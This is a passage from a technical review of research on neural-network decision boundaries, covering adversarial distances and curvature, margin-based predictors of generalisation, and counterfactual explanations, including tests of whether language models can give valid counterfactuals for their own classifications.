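| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 values, alters each by little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of this length reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to about 10%, even in the tenth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by more than four percentage points.

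The boundary could still have been farther away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and used bisection to find the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added directions, but less than in proportion to their number, and most of the growth came with the first few. In a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along them. The distances include only mixtures that reached a boundary within the permitted pixel range, which were at least 40% of mixtures for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

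These results count against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. If they did, a mixture of two directions that each led to a separate pocket would usually miss both, and the distance to the boundary would jump. The results also count against a 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples, because a sharp protrusion would be close in one direction and far away in the directions around it.

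In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between inputs that an ImageNet classifier assigned to the same class. In some pairs, one input was an adversarial example or altered noise that looked nothing like the class. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and always found a path that stayed within the class. An image adversarially altered to be classified as a puma therefore seems to lie in the same connected region as real pumas, though they tested only a sample of pairs and checked only some points along each path.

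A boundary can be close to an input in fifty perpendicular directions without having an unusual shape. If the directions all lean equally towards the nearest point of a flat boundary, each reaches the boundary at √50, or about seven, times the distance to that point. But if the first direction points exactly at the nearest point, the others run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. The later directions in the experiment must therefore have met a bend or the boundaries of other classes, unless the first direction was not exactly the shortest.

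Adversarial training also changed which classes lay near an image. In ResNet-50, the nearby classes became more varied for images from eight of the ten classes, all but birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that after this training, closeness to a class is a less reliable sign of similarity in meaning. The evidence for this is weak, because variety rose for only six classes in WideResNet-70, and for cats it rose in one architecture and fell in the other.

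The measurements cover small images and few architectures. On MNIST, the search found fewer than thirty directions for more than 95% of the images, and the boundary often lay outside the permitted pixel range. The length of a change in pixel space is also a poor measure of how different the image looks to a person. For the adversarially trained network, a change of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse still clearly looked like a horse after a change of length 1.2.

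### How the boundary bends

One can measure how a boundary bends at a point by cutting it with a plane that contains the perpendicular direction and one direction along the boundary. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best at that point. With n input dimensions, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures at each point. These are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions that includes the directions of strongest bending. On a sphere of radius 2 they all equal 1/2, and on a flat boundary they are all zero.

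In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues measured how much the decision boundary curves in different directions close to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small networks. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and clearly bent in only a few, which were largely the same across images. The researchers collected 200 of these bent directions, about 6.5% of all dimensions. They accounted for 60% to 64% of the length of an adversarial change but only 25% of the length of random noise, so the networks were most vulnerable in the directions where their boundaries bent.

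Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas from earlier curvature studies on spheres of known curvature, and they dispute them. One formula, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, was often wrong by orders of magnitude. A second formula, identical except that it scales the gradient to length one, had an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. Nine correct curvatures and one superfluous zero would produce exactly that error. So the finding that the boundary is mostly flat still holds if the 2017 code scaled the gradient, a step the printed formula omits.

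The boundary can be closer to an image when the network's error curves upwards. Suppose the network misclassifies an image once its error has risen by 1, and the error has slope 1 at the image. If the slope stays constant, the boundary is 1 unit away. If the error curves upwards with a second derivative of 4, it rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, and the boundary is only 0.5 units away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for many dimensions in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They also found that a few extra passes of training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of the error around test images.

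That could have been a side effect, so they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |

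Lower curvature alone thus produced most of the benefit. But this was the curvature of the error as a function of the input, which is related to the curvature of the boundary but not the same.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at points near 50 of their images, using networks with smooth activation functions. They counted curvature as positive where the boundary bends round the image, as a sphere does round its centre, and as negative where it bends away. Every point had both positive and negative curvature. Near images, the ordinary network's boundary bent away on average, as in the 2017 study, and it bent more strongly within the directions found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to images but also midway between images of different classes.

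### The dispute over flatness

Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating up decision boundaries*, reached a different conclusion by treating the boundary as a source of heat. A jagged surface gives off more heat than a smooth one around the same volume, which is why old radiators have ribs. The heat that reaches a point depends on the chance that a randomly wandering particle from that point will hit the surface. So the researchers started random paths at an image and counted how many ran into a region of wrong answers. Their measure is

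τ = ψ^(n/(n−2)) / μ,

where ψ is the share of paths that hit and μ is the share of wrong answers in a ball around the image. In thousands of dimensions the exponent is practically 1. For a flat boundary τ is then about 2, because every path that ends beyond the boundary has a mirror image that crosses it and comes back. Thin spikes raise τ, since they take up very little volume for the number of paths that touch them.

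They compared networks with ordinary training, adversarial training and training on noisy images, using 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each image they chose a ball in which 1% of the volume was misclassified. Adversarial and noise training made the boundary flatter according to an older measure based on distance and volume. But τ did not settle at the value for a flat boundary. Values above 10, a sign of spikes, occurred for up to 1.3% of images after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after noise training.

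The Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, a popular account by two of the researchers, concludes that even robust networks have "locally sharp and jagged surfaces", which goes further than the figures in the paper support. For CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues note that a smooth surface with a radius of curvature about 12 times the radius of the ball would give a similar τ. A very gentle bend is therefore enough to explain the result for most images, and there are clear signs of spikes for only two or three images in a hundred.

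Much of the apparent conflict with Paiton and colleagues arises because the two studies measure different things. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at the points nearest to an image. The heat study uses a far larger region, a ball whose radius would be about 24 times the margin if the boundary were flat in 3,072 dimensions. The ball therefore includes distant parts of the boundary, which adversarial training may flatten less.

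Enlarging the boundary also affects the two measures differently. If adversarial training moved the boundary outwards by enlarging it fourfold, every curvature would fall to a quarter, but τ would stay the same because the ball would grow too. The boundary would count as flatter in one study and unchanged in the other. Multiplying each curvature by the margin would remove this difference. There is good evidence that adversarial training reduces curvature near images, but not that it makes the boundary flat relative to its new distance from them.

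### Real images as a thin sheet

Several accounts explain why the boundary is so close to real images by where those images lie in the input space. Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, and real images seem to occupy a thin, low-dimensional sheet, often called a manifold. In training, the boundary is evaluated only by how it divides this sheet.

In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin argued that the boundary can lean far over towards the sheet of real images without any loss of accuracy. Suppose all real images lie on a horizontal line, with the two classes to the left and right of zero. A vertical boundary through zero is 10 units from an image at position 10. A boundary through zero that rises only 1 unit for every 100 units across classifies every real image the same way, but passes within 0.1 units of that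 image. Tanay and Griffin offer this tilt as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, which attributes adversarial examples to the large number of dimensions. They find that explanation unconvincing because linear models don't have this problem with some classes of images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

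Shamir and colleagues go further and propose that the boundary lies close to the whole sheet of real images. In their model, training first brings the boundary there and then bends it into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below images of one class and just above images of the other. The shortest way across the boundary is then perpendicular to the sheet, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise rather than like the new class.

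To test this, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder and split adversarial changes into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the class. The part along the sheet hardly affected the logits, but it made visual sense. For example, when the change was meant to turn an 8 into a 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found further support using an artificial visual task with a known true boundary. Keeping adversarial changes on the sheet removed 90% of the errors, and most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

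There is good support for the claim that most adversarial changes leave the sheet, but the dimples are more doubtful. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples and force the boundary into sharper turns, while Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary bent less after such training. Near an image, the reason could simply be that the floor of a dimple is flat. But the boundary also became flatter midway between images of different classes, where the dimple model implies sharper turns.

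## Whether boundary shape predicts accuracy on new data

A network generalises well if it is nearly as accurate on new inputs as on its training data, and the difference between the two accuracies is called the generalisation gap. Intuitively, a simple boundary that stays far from the training data should keep this gap small. If the distance to the boundary, or margin, is large, a new image can differ somewhat from the training images of its class and still fall on the right side. A boundary that winds around individual training images has probably fitted peculiarities that new images won't share. For support vector machines, statistical theory supports the claim that large margins help keep the gap small.

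Deep networks with larger margins, meaning greater distances between data points and the decision boundary, aren't always more accurate on new data. Mickisch and colleagues found that margins shrank during training while accuracy on test images rose. Adversarial training enlarges margins but often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If the boundary's position or shape does predict generalisation, the relationship must depend on where and how one measures the boundary.

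### Margins in hidden layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured margins at hidden layers. They treated a hidden layer's activations as the input to the remaining layers and used a single DeepFool step to estimate the distance from those activations to the boundary between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class.

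The scale of the raw distances to the boundary is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged but doubles every distance measured in the activations between them. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each distance by the overall spread of those activations, which also doubles.

They summarized the distances at the input and at each of three hidden layers with five numbers, such as the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The networks were 216 convolutional and 216 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Among networks left out of the fitting, the formula explained 90%, 81% and 96% of the variation in the gap, respectively. An earlier measure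 that used only the margin at the input did worse than guessing the average gap in all three groups.

In one comparison, a network with 85.1% test accuracy had larger margins in its hidden layers than a network with 55.2%, but slightly smaller margins at the input.

A small gap does not always mean high accuracy. Jiang and colleagues produced some of their small gaps by restricting the weights so heavily that training accuracy fell. They also fitted their formula to networks whose gaps were already known, so someone with a single new network would have to train many similar ones before using it.

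### Margins along the main directions of the data

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, found that input margins can predict accuracy on new data if the search for the boundary is restricted to certain directions. Their reasoning fits the view that real images lie on a thin sheet. In handwritten digits, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Changing those pixels may cross the boundary, but no new digit is likely to contain that change, so a short distance to the boundary in that direction is a poor guide to accuracy on new digits.

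They used principal component analysis to find the directions p₁, p₂, … in which the training images vary most. They kept between three and eight directions, depending on the dataset, and looked for boundary points only among inputs of the form

x + β₁p₁ + … + βₘpₘ.

The search uses a modified version of DeepFool. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen directions, moves a quarter of the calculated step each time, and keeps pixel values within the range found in the data. A network's score, called its constrained margin, is the average distance to the decision boundary for up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

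For example, the linear classifier from the start of the report has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. At the point (4, 2), its score is 10 and its margin is 2. If the data vary only along x₁, its constrained margin is 10/3, or about 3.33. A second classifier with the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 12 has the same ordinary margin at that point, but its constrained margin is only 2.5, so it tolerates less of the variation that occurs in the data.

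Mouton and colleagues tested the method on 550 networks, in eight groups, from the 2020 Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition. All the networks had almost no training error, so ranking them by the gap between training and test accuracy is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The table gives the rank correlation between average margin and test accuracy, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

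| Training images | Constrained | Ordinary input | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, activations rescaled | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, not rescaled | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
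| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.66 means that the measure orders 83% of pairs of networks correctly. A correlation of 0.24 means that it orders 62% correctly, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether the improvement came simply from searching fewer directions. In two of the groups, they repeated the search with ten components at a time, starting further down the list each time. The correlation weakened steadily and eventually turned negative, so the choice of directions matters.

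The method still has trouble comparing networks of different depths. Among the first CIFAR-10 networks, margin was clearly related to accuracy both for those with two convolutional layers and for those with six, but the relation differed between the two groups. The method would also fail on data whose classes differ mainly in a direction in which the data vary little, because principal component analysis ignores the labels.

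### Counting decision regions

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of decision boundaries rather than their distance. They drew straight segments between random pairs of training images and counted the stretches over which the predicted class stayed the same, much as DeepDIG's input-space measure counts class changes. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The average count correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.98 within each kind of network and 0.93 across all three.

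These are strong results for such a simple measure, but they apply to fully trained networks. When Li and colleagues tracked ResNet-18 networks during training, the correlation was −0.53 after 20 passes through the data and reached 0.98 only after 100. Between those points, the average gap rose from 11.2 to 30.4 percentage points, while the average count barely changed, from 3.14 to 3.25. The count therefore can't show when a particular network begins to overfit.

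A training setting can also affect both the count and the gap. A high learning rate, for instance, lowers both, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. The competition's score tries to allow for this by calculating how much information a measure gives about the gap once the training settings are known. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, applied this score to region counts on planes through three training images of the same class. On the competition's four test groups, the plain count scored 17.0, compared with 27.3 for constrained margins.

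The share of the plane that the network assigned to another class worked better, scoring 25.9. Small and large stray regions add equally to a count, but a new image is more likely to land in a large one.

### The size of the boundary

Burfitt and colleagues measure how much decision boundary lies in a given part of the input space. They call this the boundary's volume, though it is a length when the input space has two dimensions and an area when it has three. A crumpled boundary has more volume than a smooth one.

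Measuring this directly is impractical in thousands of dimensions, so they surround the boundary with a thin tube, made up of all inputs within a small distance ε of it. A formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 relates the tube's volume V to the boundary's size A:

V = 2εA + (2/3)k₂ε³ + …

The number k₂ and the later terms depend on curvature. For a sphere of radius 2, A is 16π and the exact volume of the tube is 32πε + (8/3)πε³. With ε = 0.1, the second term adds less than 0.1%. The volume of a thin enough tube is therefore almost proportional to the size of the boundary. The formula requires a smooth boundary. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, which Burfitt and colleagues assume approximate a smooth boundary.

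They estimate the tube's volume by drawing 100,000 random points in the chosen region and finding the share that lies in the tube. If the share is 5%, the sampling error is about ±0.14 percentage points, regardless of the number of dimensions.

They count a point as inside the tube if the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a step of size ε, changes its class. In the experiments ε was at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness step of an ordinary image file. A network is nearly linear over so short a distance, which suits a one-step attack. The attack can still miss the boundary, so the result is a lower bound on the tube's volume. The attack fails completely where the gradient is zero. Burfitt and colleagues often saw zero gradients far from the boundary in networks trained well past their best test performance.

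They measured the volume in small cubes around training images and around boundary points, which they found by bisecting between images of different classes. They then trained ten networks at each of six dropout rates from 0 to 0.5. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting. The table shows the results for convolutional networks. SGD and Adam are two algorithms for adjusting the weights.

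| Data and training algorithm | Dropout rate with the best test accuracy | Rate with the least boundary near training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | highest tested | highest tested |
| MNIST, Adam | about 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Adam | 0.3–0.4 | about 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | levels off at 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 |

Near the training images, the most accurate convolutional networks had close to the smallest boundary volume. Burfitt and colleagues describe volume as "inversely proportional" to accuracy, which is too strong, because in some cases accuracy was still rising after the volume had passed its minimum. Between the classes, the volume generally grew with the dropout rate, so the more accurate networks often had more boundary there. Training also lasted longer at higher dropout rates, which could explain part of either trend.

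Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On MNIST, as dropout increased, the volume between classes fell under SGD but rose under Adam. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume near training images kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was largest. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because a maximum or a minimum of either volume would count as a turning point.

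### Complexity that disappears during training

In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) found that the decision boundary in representation space was no longer complex by the end of training. Yao trained VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the last hidden layer's activations for the cat and dog training images along their two main directions. A nearly straight line separated the two classes in the finished network, which classified every training image correctly. In versions saved slightly earlier, with training accuracy of about 99.5% to 99.9%, the classes overlapped and the boundary had blurred, irregular patches.

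The straight line is less surprising than Yao suggests, because the boundary between two classes in the last hidden layer is flat by construction at every stage of training. The irregular patches come from the plotting method, which assigns each point on the plane the average activations of the nearest training images. The actual change during training is that the classes stop overlapping.

In the version with 99.87% training accuracy, cats overlapped with dogs more than with any other class, and networks also confuse cats and dogs most often on test images. This overlap is no longer visible in the finished network's training images. With the Adam algorithm, too, the test images in the finished network looked more like the training images in an earlier version than like those in the finished one. The evidence is mainly pictures of a few networks, and Yao gives no measure of how well the overlap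 predicts accuracy.

Li and colleagues seem to find the reverse, since their region counts become informative only late in training. But they compare whole networks by counting regions between training images in input space, whereas Yao compares pairs of classes by where the training images lie in representation space. Once a network has separated all its training images, you can learn little about its mistakes from their positions, but there can still be stray regions between them.

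### Agreement between training runs

Training begins with random weights and presents the data in random order, so each run produces a somewhat different boundary. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines boundary variability as the probability that two networks from separate runs assign different classes to a random input. Lei, He and colleagues estimated it by comparing ten runs on 100,000 artificial images that resembled the training data.

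Variability was lower when test accuracy was higher, across three architectures and several kinds of training. It also rose and fell with test error during training, even when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Across 50 architectures with five runs each, the rank correlation between variability and test accuracy had an absolute value above 0.9.

Part of this relation is a matter of logic. If two networks give different answers for an image, at least one must be wrong. Lei and colleagues prove that, when the disagreement rate is V, the average error is at least

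1 − √(1 − V).

With 19% disagreement, the error is at least 10%. Low disagreement does not guarantee low error, because runs that all make the same mistakes agree perfectly. Variability also does not measure the boundary's shape, since a very crooked boundary that came out the same in every run would have a variability of zero. Measuring variability is practical in that it needs no labels, but it requires training the same network several times.

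### Two meanings of a complex boundary

In *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) argue that robust training, such as adversarial training, needs a more complex boundary than ordinary training. They use "complexity" to mean the number of flat pieces in the boundary. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter near images, because a boundary can gain pieces and still bend more gently. For example, a square turns by 90 degrees at each corner, while a regular polygon with a hundred sides turns by only 3.6 degrees.

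The argument concerns how the training data are arranged. Suppose two images of class B lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and an image of class A lies some distance above the line. A straight boundary can separate A from B. Now suppose robust training requires everything within a certain distance of the A image to be in class A, and this includes the point 1 on the line. Any straight boundary that keeps 0 and 2 on the same side also keeps 1 on that side, so the boundary has to bend to put 1 in class A.

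Kienitz and colleagues apply this idea to every training image. They take the image's nearest neighbours from another class, as many as there are input dimensions, and calculate the distance from the image to the closest weighted mixture of those neighbours. The smallest such distance in the dataset, R*, is the size of change at which robust training begins to need extra pieces. For CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578, while half the shortest distance between two images of different classes is 1.375. A limit based only on pairs of images would therefore be too high.

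A test of whether real networks behave this way compared thirteen published robust networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same design, using 132 mixtures that lay especially close to a training image. In the four comparisons printed in the main paper, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the mixtures the same class as the nearby image, while the ordinary networks did so for 50% to 62%. This evidence is indirect because nobody counted the pieces, and it depends on the assumption that extra pieces around one group of images make the whole boundary more complex.

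Most of the mixtures were blurred pictures with no recognisable object. Labelling such a picture "cat" amounts to training on a wrong label. Test accuracy fell when Kienitz and colleagues added a larger set of mixtures to the CIFAR-10 training data, each labelled with the class of the nearby image. This may explain part of the accuracy lost in robust training. A common setting allows every pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have a length of up to 1.74, three times R*.

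Lei and colleagues also argue that adversarial training makes the boundary more complex, but they define complexity differently, as the amount of training data needed to reconstruct roughly the same boundary. In their experiments, adversarial training raised variability between runs and lowered test accuracy. Curvature near images, the number of flat pieces and the data needed for reconstruction can change in different directions, so a claim about "simple" boundaries is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

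### Correlation and cause

Training networks directly for a large margin or a simple boundary has so far mostly failed to raise accuracy. Accuracy should have risen if either property caused better generalisation. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel cite attempts that enlarged margins during training but did not improve generalisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the curvature of the error, which made a network harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered images.

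Those attempts do not rule out a causal role for the more predictive measures, because they enlarged margins in every direction, including those in which real images hardly vary. Mouton and colleagues suggest training for larger constrained margins instead, but they did not test this.

Mixup, which trains a network on weighted mixtures of two images and their labels, comes closest to a successful intervention. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the number of regions and improved generalisation. But mixup acts directly on the segments where they count regions, so a lower count there is expected and may not be why accuracy improved. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images improved accuracy more than the drop in region count would predict, so generalisation must also depend on something the count doesn't measure.

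Another possibility is that difficult data cause both complex boundaries and poor generalisation. Lei and colleagues make this argument for curvature, and warn that studying the boundary's geometry without the data can mislead. Their argument explains why a network does worse on some datasets than on others, but not why networks trained on the same images differ, which is what the competition tests.

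The cause matters less to someone who only wants to choose between trained networks, and the most direct way to choose is still to compare their accuracy on a labelled test set. When labels are scarce, constrained margins are an alternative that takes only a minute or two per network to compute. Another option is to measure accuracy on artificial images from a generator. Mouton and colleagues describe this as very predictive, but it doesn't explain why one network generalises better than another.

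## Explaining one decision by the nearest input that changes it

Someone refused a loan because of a network's decision would find it more useful to know what changes to the application would have led to a different decision than to see averages over thousands of inputs. Researchers call an altered input offered for this purpose a counterfactual explanation, and many look for the one that differs least from the original input.

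### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any input on the decision boundary a flip point and explain a decision by the closest one. Let zᵢ(x) be the probability that the network gives class i. For an input x in class i, the closest flip point with class j is the x̂ that minimises

‖x̂ − x‖, subject to zᵢ(x̂) = zⱼ(x̂) and zᵢ(x̂) > zₖ(x̂) for every other class k.

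With ten classes, each input has nine such problems, and the shortest of the nine distances is the margin. Further constraints can keep pixel values in range or ensure that a person's record has exactly one marital status. The network is undecided at the flip point, so a counterfactual explanation has to go just past it.

Their solver is a homotopy method, which starts with an easy version of a problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. It first changes the constants in the network's last layer until classes i and j tie at x. It also stretches the activation functions so that the gradients are neither too small nor too large to be useful. After these changes, x is its own closest flip point. The method then restores the original network, usually in no more than ten steps, and at each step searches for the closest flip point again, starting from the previous one.

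In the earlier circle example, with the score x₁² + x₂² − 4, changing the constant from −4 to −9 puts the input (3, 0) on the boundary. As the constant returns to −4 in five equal steps, the circle shrinks and the closest flip point moves from (3, 0) to (2.83, 0), then to (2.65, 0), and reaches (2, 0) at the fifth step.

For images this took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. Like DeepFool, the method can miss a closer boundary point. In a follow-up paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared their solver with three standard optimisation packages, and the algorithms almost always found the same point. This is encouraging, though searches that start from the same image could all miss the same closer point.

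The network classified a handwritten 8 as a 3, with a probability of 98%. But the closest flip point between 3 and 8 was only 0.16 away, while the next closest, between 3 and 5, was 0.56 away. A user who saw these distances would know that the answer was unreliable and that 8 was the most likely alternative. The user could not have learned this from the probabilities, since more than 73% of the network's mistakes had a probability of at least 80%.

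On a breast cancer dataset, the closest flip point was on average 0.022 away from misclassified test cases and 0.103 away from correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues also found small margins for misclassified images, but the breast cancer test set had only about six misclassified cases.

### When a linear explanation misleads

LIME, a popular alternative from 2016, explains a decision without searching for the boundary. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model to them. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. This assumes that the network behaves almost linearly around the input.

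Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a linear estimate of an image's distance to the boundary on a 12-layer network that told ships from aeroplanes. The estimate divides the score by its slope. They compared it with the distance to the closest flip point. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the estimate was too small by a factor of about two. For images farther away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. The direction of steepest slope also often pointed well away from the closest flip point, and the angle between the two directions tended to grow with distance from the boundary.

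They conclude that the boundary is far from linear, but a linear estimate can fail even when the boundary is flat. Cubing the score of the linear classifier from the start of the report gives (3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10)³ and leaves the boundary where it was, 2 units from (4, 2). At that point the score is now 1,000 and the slope is 1,500. The linear estimate still gives exactly the right direction, but it puts the distance at 1,000/1,500, or about 0.67, which is a third of the true value.

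Something similar may explain much of the error in the ship experiment. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the direction of steepest slope until the class changed, instead of extrapolating, the distance they found was on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. For 7% of the images, this search left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

The straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ships are better evidence that the boundary bends. A flat boundary would keep every such line inside the ship region, but 11% of the lines left it. These lines are long, though, so they do not show that the boundary bends close to any particular image. The experiment also did not test LIME itself, which fits a neighbourhood of samples rather than extrapolating from one point. It shows most clearly that a linear explanation needs checking against the network,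 which takes little compute using bisection along the suggested direction.

### Noise and changes a person could make

The closest flip point can be accurate and still useless as an explanation. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give the example of a photograph of a ship that a network misclassified as an aeroplane. The photograph and its closest flip point are hard to tell apart by eye. Their similarity shows that the decision was fragile, but a person can't learn from it which features of the ship led the network to classify it as an aeroplane.

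The other example is a network that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person above that line, the closest flip point shortens the working week from 60 to 59.8 hours, slightly changes capital gains and losses, and moves the person from a private employer to a state government. It also changes the type of marriage and the person's race, from white to Asian or Pacific Islander.

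This list depends partly on how distance is measured. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary scaled working hours so that 120 hours became 100 units, and gave each race its own input of 0 or 1. Changing race therefore adds a distance of √2, as much as changing the working week by 1.7 hours. They call their scaling suboptimal and recommend that people who know the application choose the measure.

Adding the constraint x̂ₖ = xₖ for every feature k that a person can't change gives an explanation the person could act on. In the linear example, if the second number of (4, 2) has to stay the same, the closest flip point is (0.67, 2) instead of (2.8, 0.4). Reaching it takes a larger change, but one that is possible for the person to make.

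This doesn't help with photographs, where any pixel can change. There the constraint has to keep x̂ on or near the low-dimensional surface where real images seem to lie. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, cite user studies in which people editing misclassified images made larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did.

The right constraint also depends on who the explanation is for. An applicant can't act on the fact that being of another race would have changed the result, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know it, and fixing race in the search would hide it. Among people whose recorded income was $50,000 or less, the closest flip point changed gender from female to male for 11% and from male to female for only 0.2%.

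### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A language model can also act as a classifier, for example when a prompt describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. A user can then ask the model which changes to the description would have reversed its answer, instead of solving an optimisation problem to find them. When the model may give only two answers, it is easy to test whether a proposed change reverses the decision.

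Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran this test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six datasets. Each model classified a text, edited the text to try to change its own answer to a given target, and then classified the edited text. An edit was valid if the new answer matched the target. For the sentiment of film reviews, 42% to 99% of edits were valid, depending on the model. For school mathematics problems, the range was 0% to 13%.

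Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to one such problem and then had to change the text so that its answer would be 25. It raised one weight from 2 to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and answered 26 when given the edited problem. The failure is partly arithmetical, because the model had to produce an exact answer. The mathematics results are therefore weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the film review results.

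Results also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still visible to the model. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small gave the target answer to 86% of its edited mathematics problems when it could see the conversation and 0% when it could not. The conversation contains the target, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem, and a fair test therefore requires a new conversation.

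In the figures Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report for the basic prompt, the larger model of a family produced valid edits more often than the smaller one in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they write that smaller models did so more often.

They also measured how much of the text each model changed, but could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked, because a text has too many possible edits to try them all.

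### Mapping the whole boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem with tasks small enough to query exhaustively:

- **Income:** from age and education, predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 (1,920 possible inputs).
- **House prices:** from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, predict whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 inputs).
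- **Heart disease:** from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, predict whether a patient has the disease (1,936 inputs).

They asked each model about every possible input, which gave them its complete boundary on the task. Then, for every input, they asked the model for a counterfactual and looked up whether it was valid.

The distance between two inputs is the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's range. For example, making a house 500 square feet smaller changes one of four features by 500/9,500, which is a distance of 0.013. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus the distance from the original to the nearest input with the other answer. With an excess of 0.5, the counterfactual changes the features by an average of half their range more than necessary.

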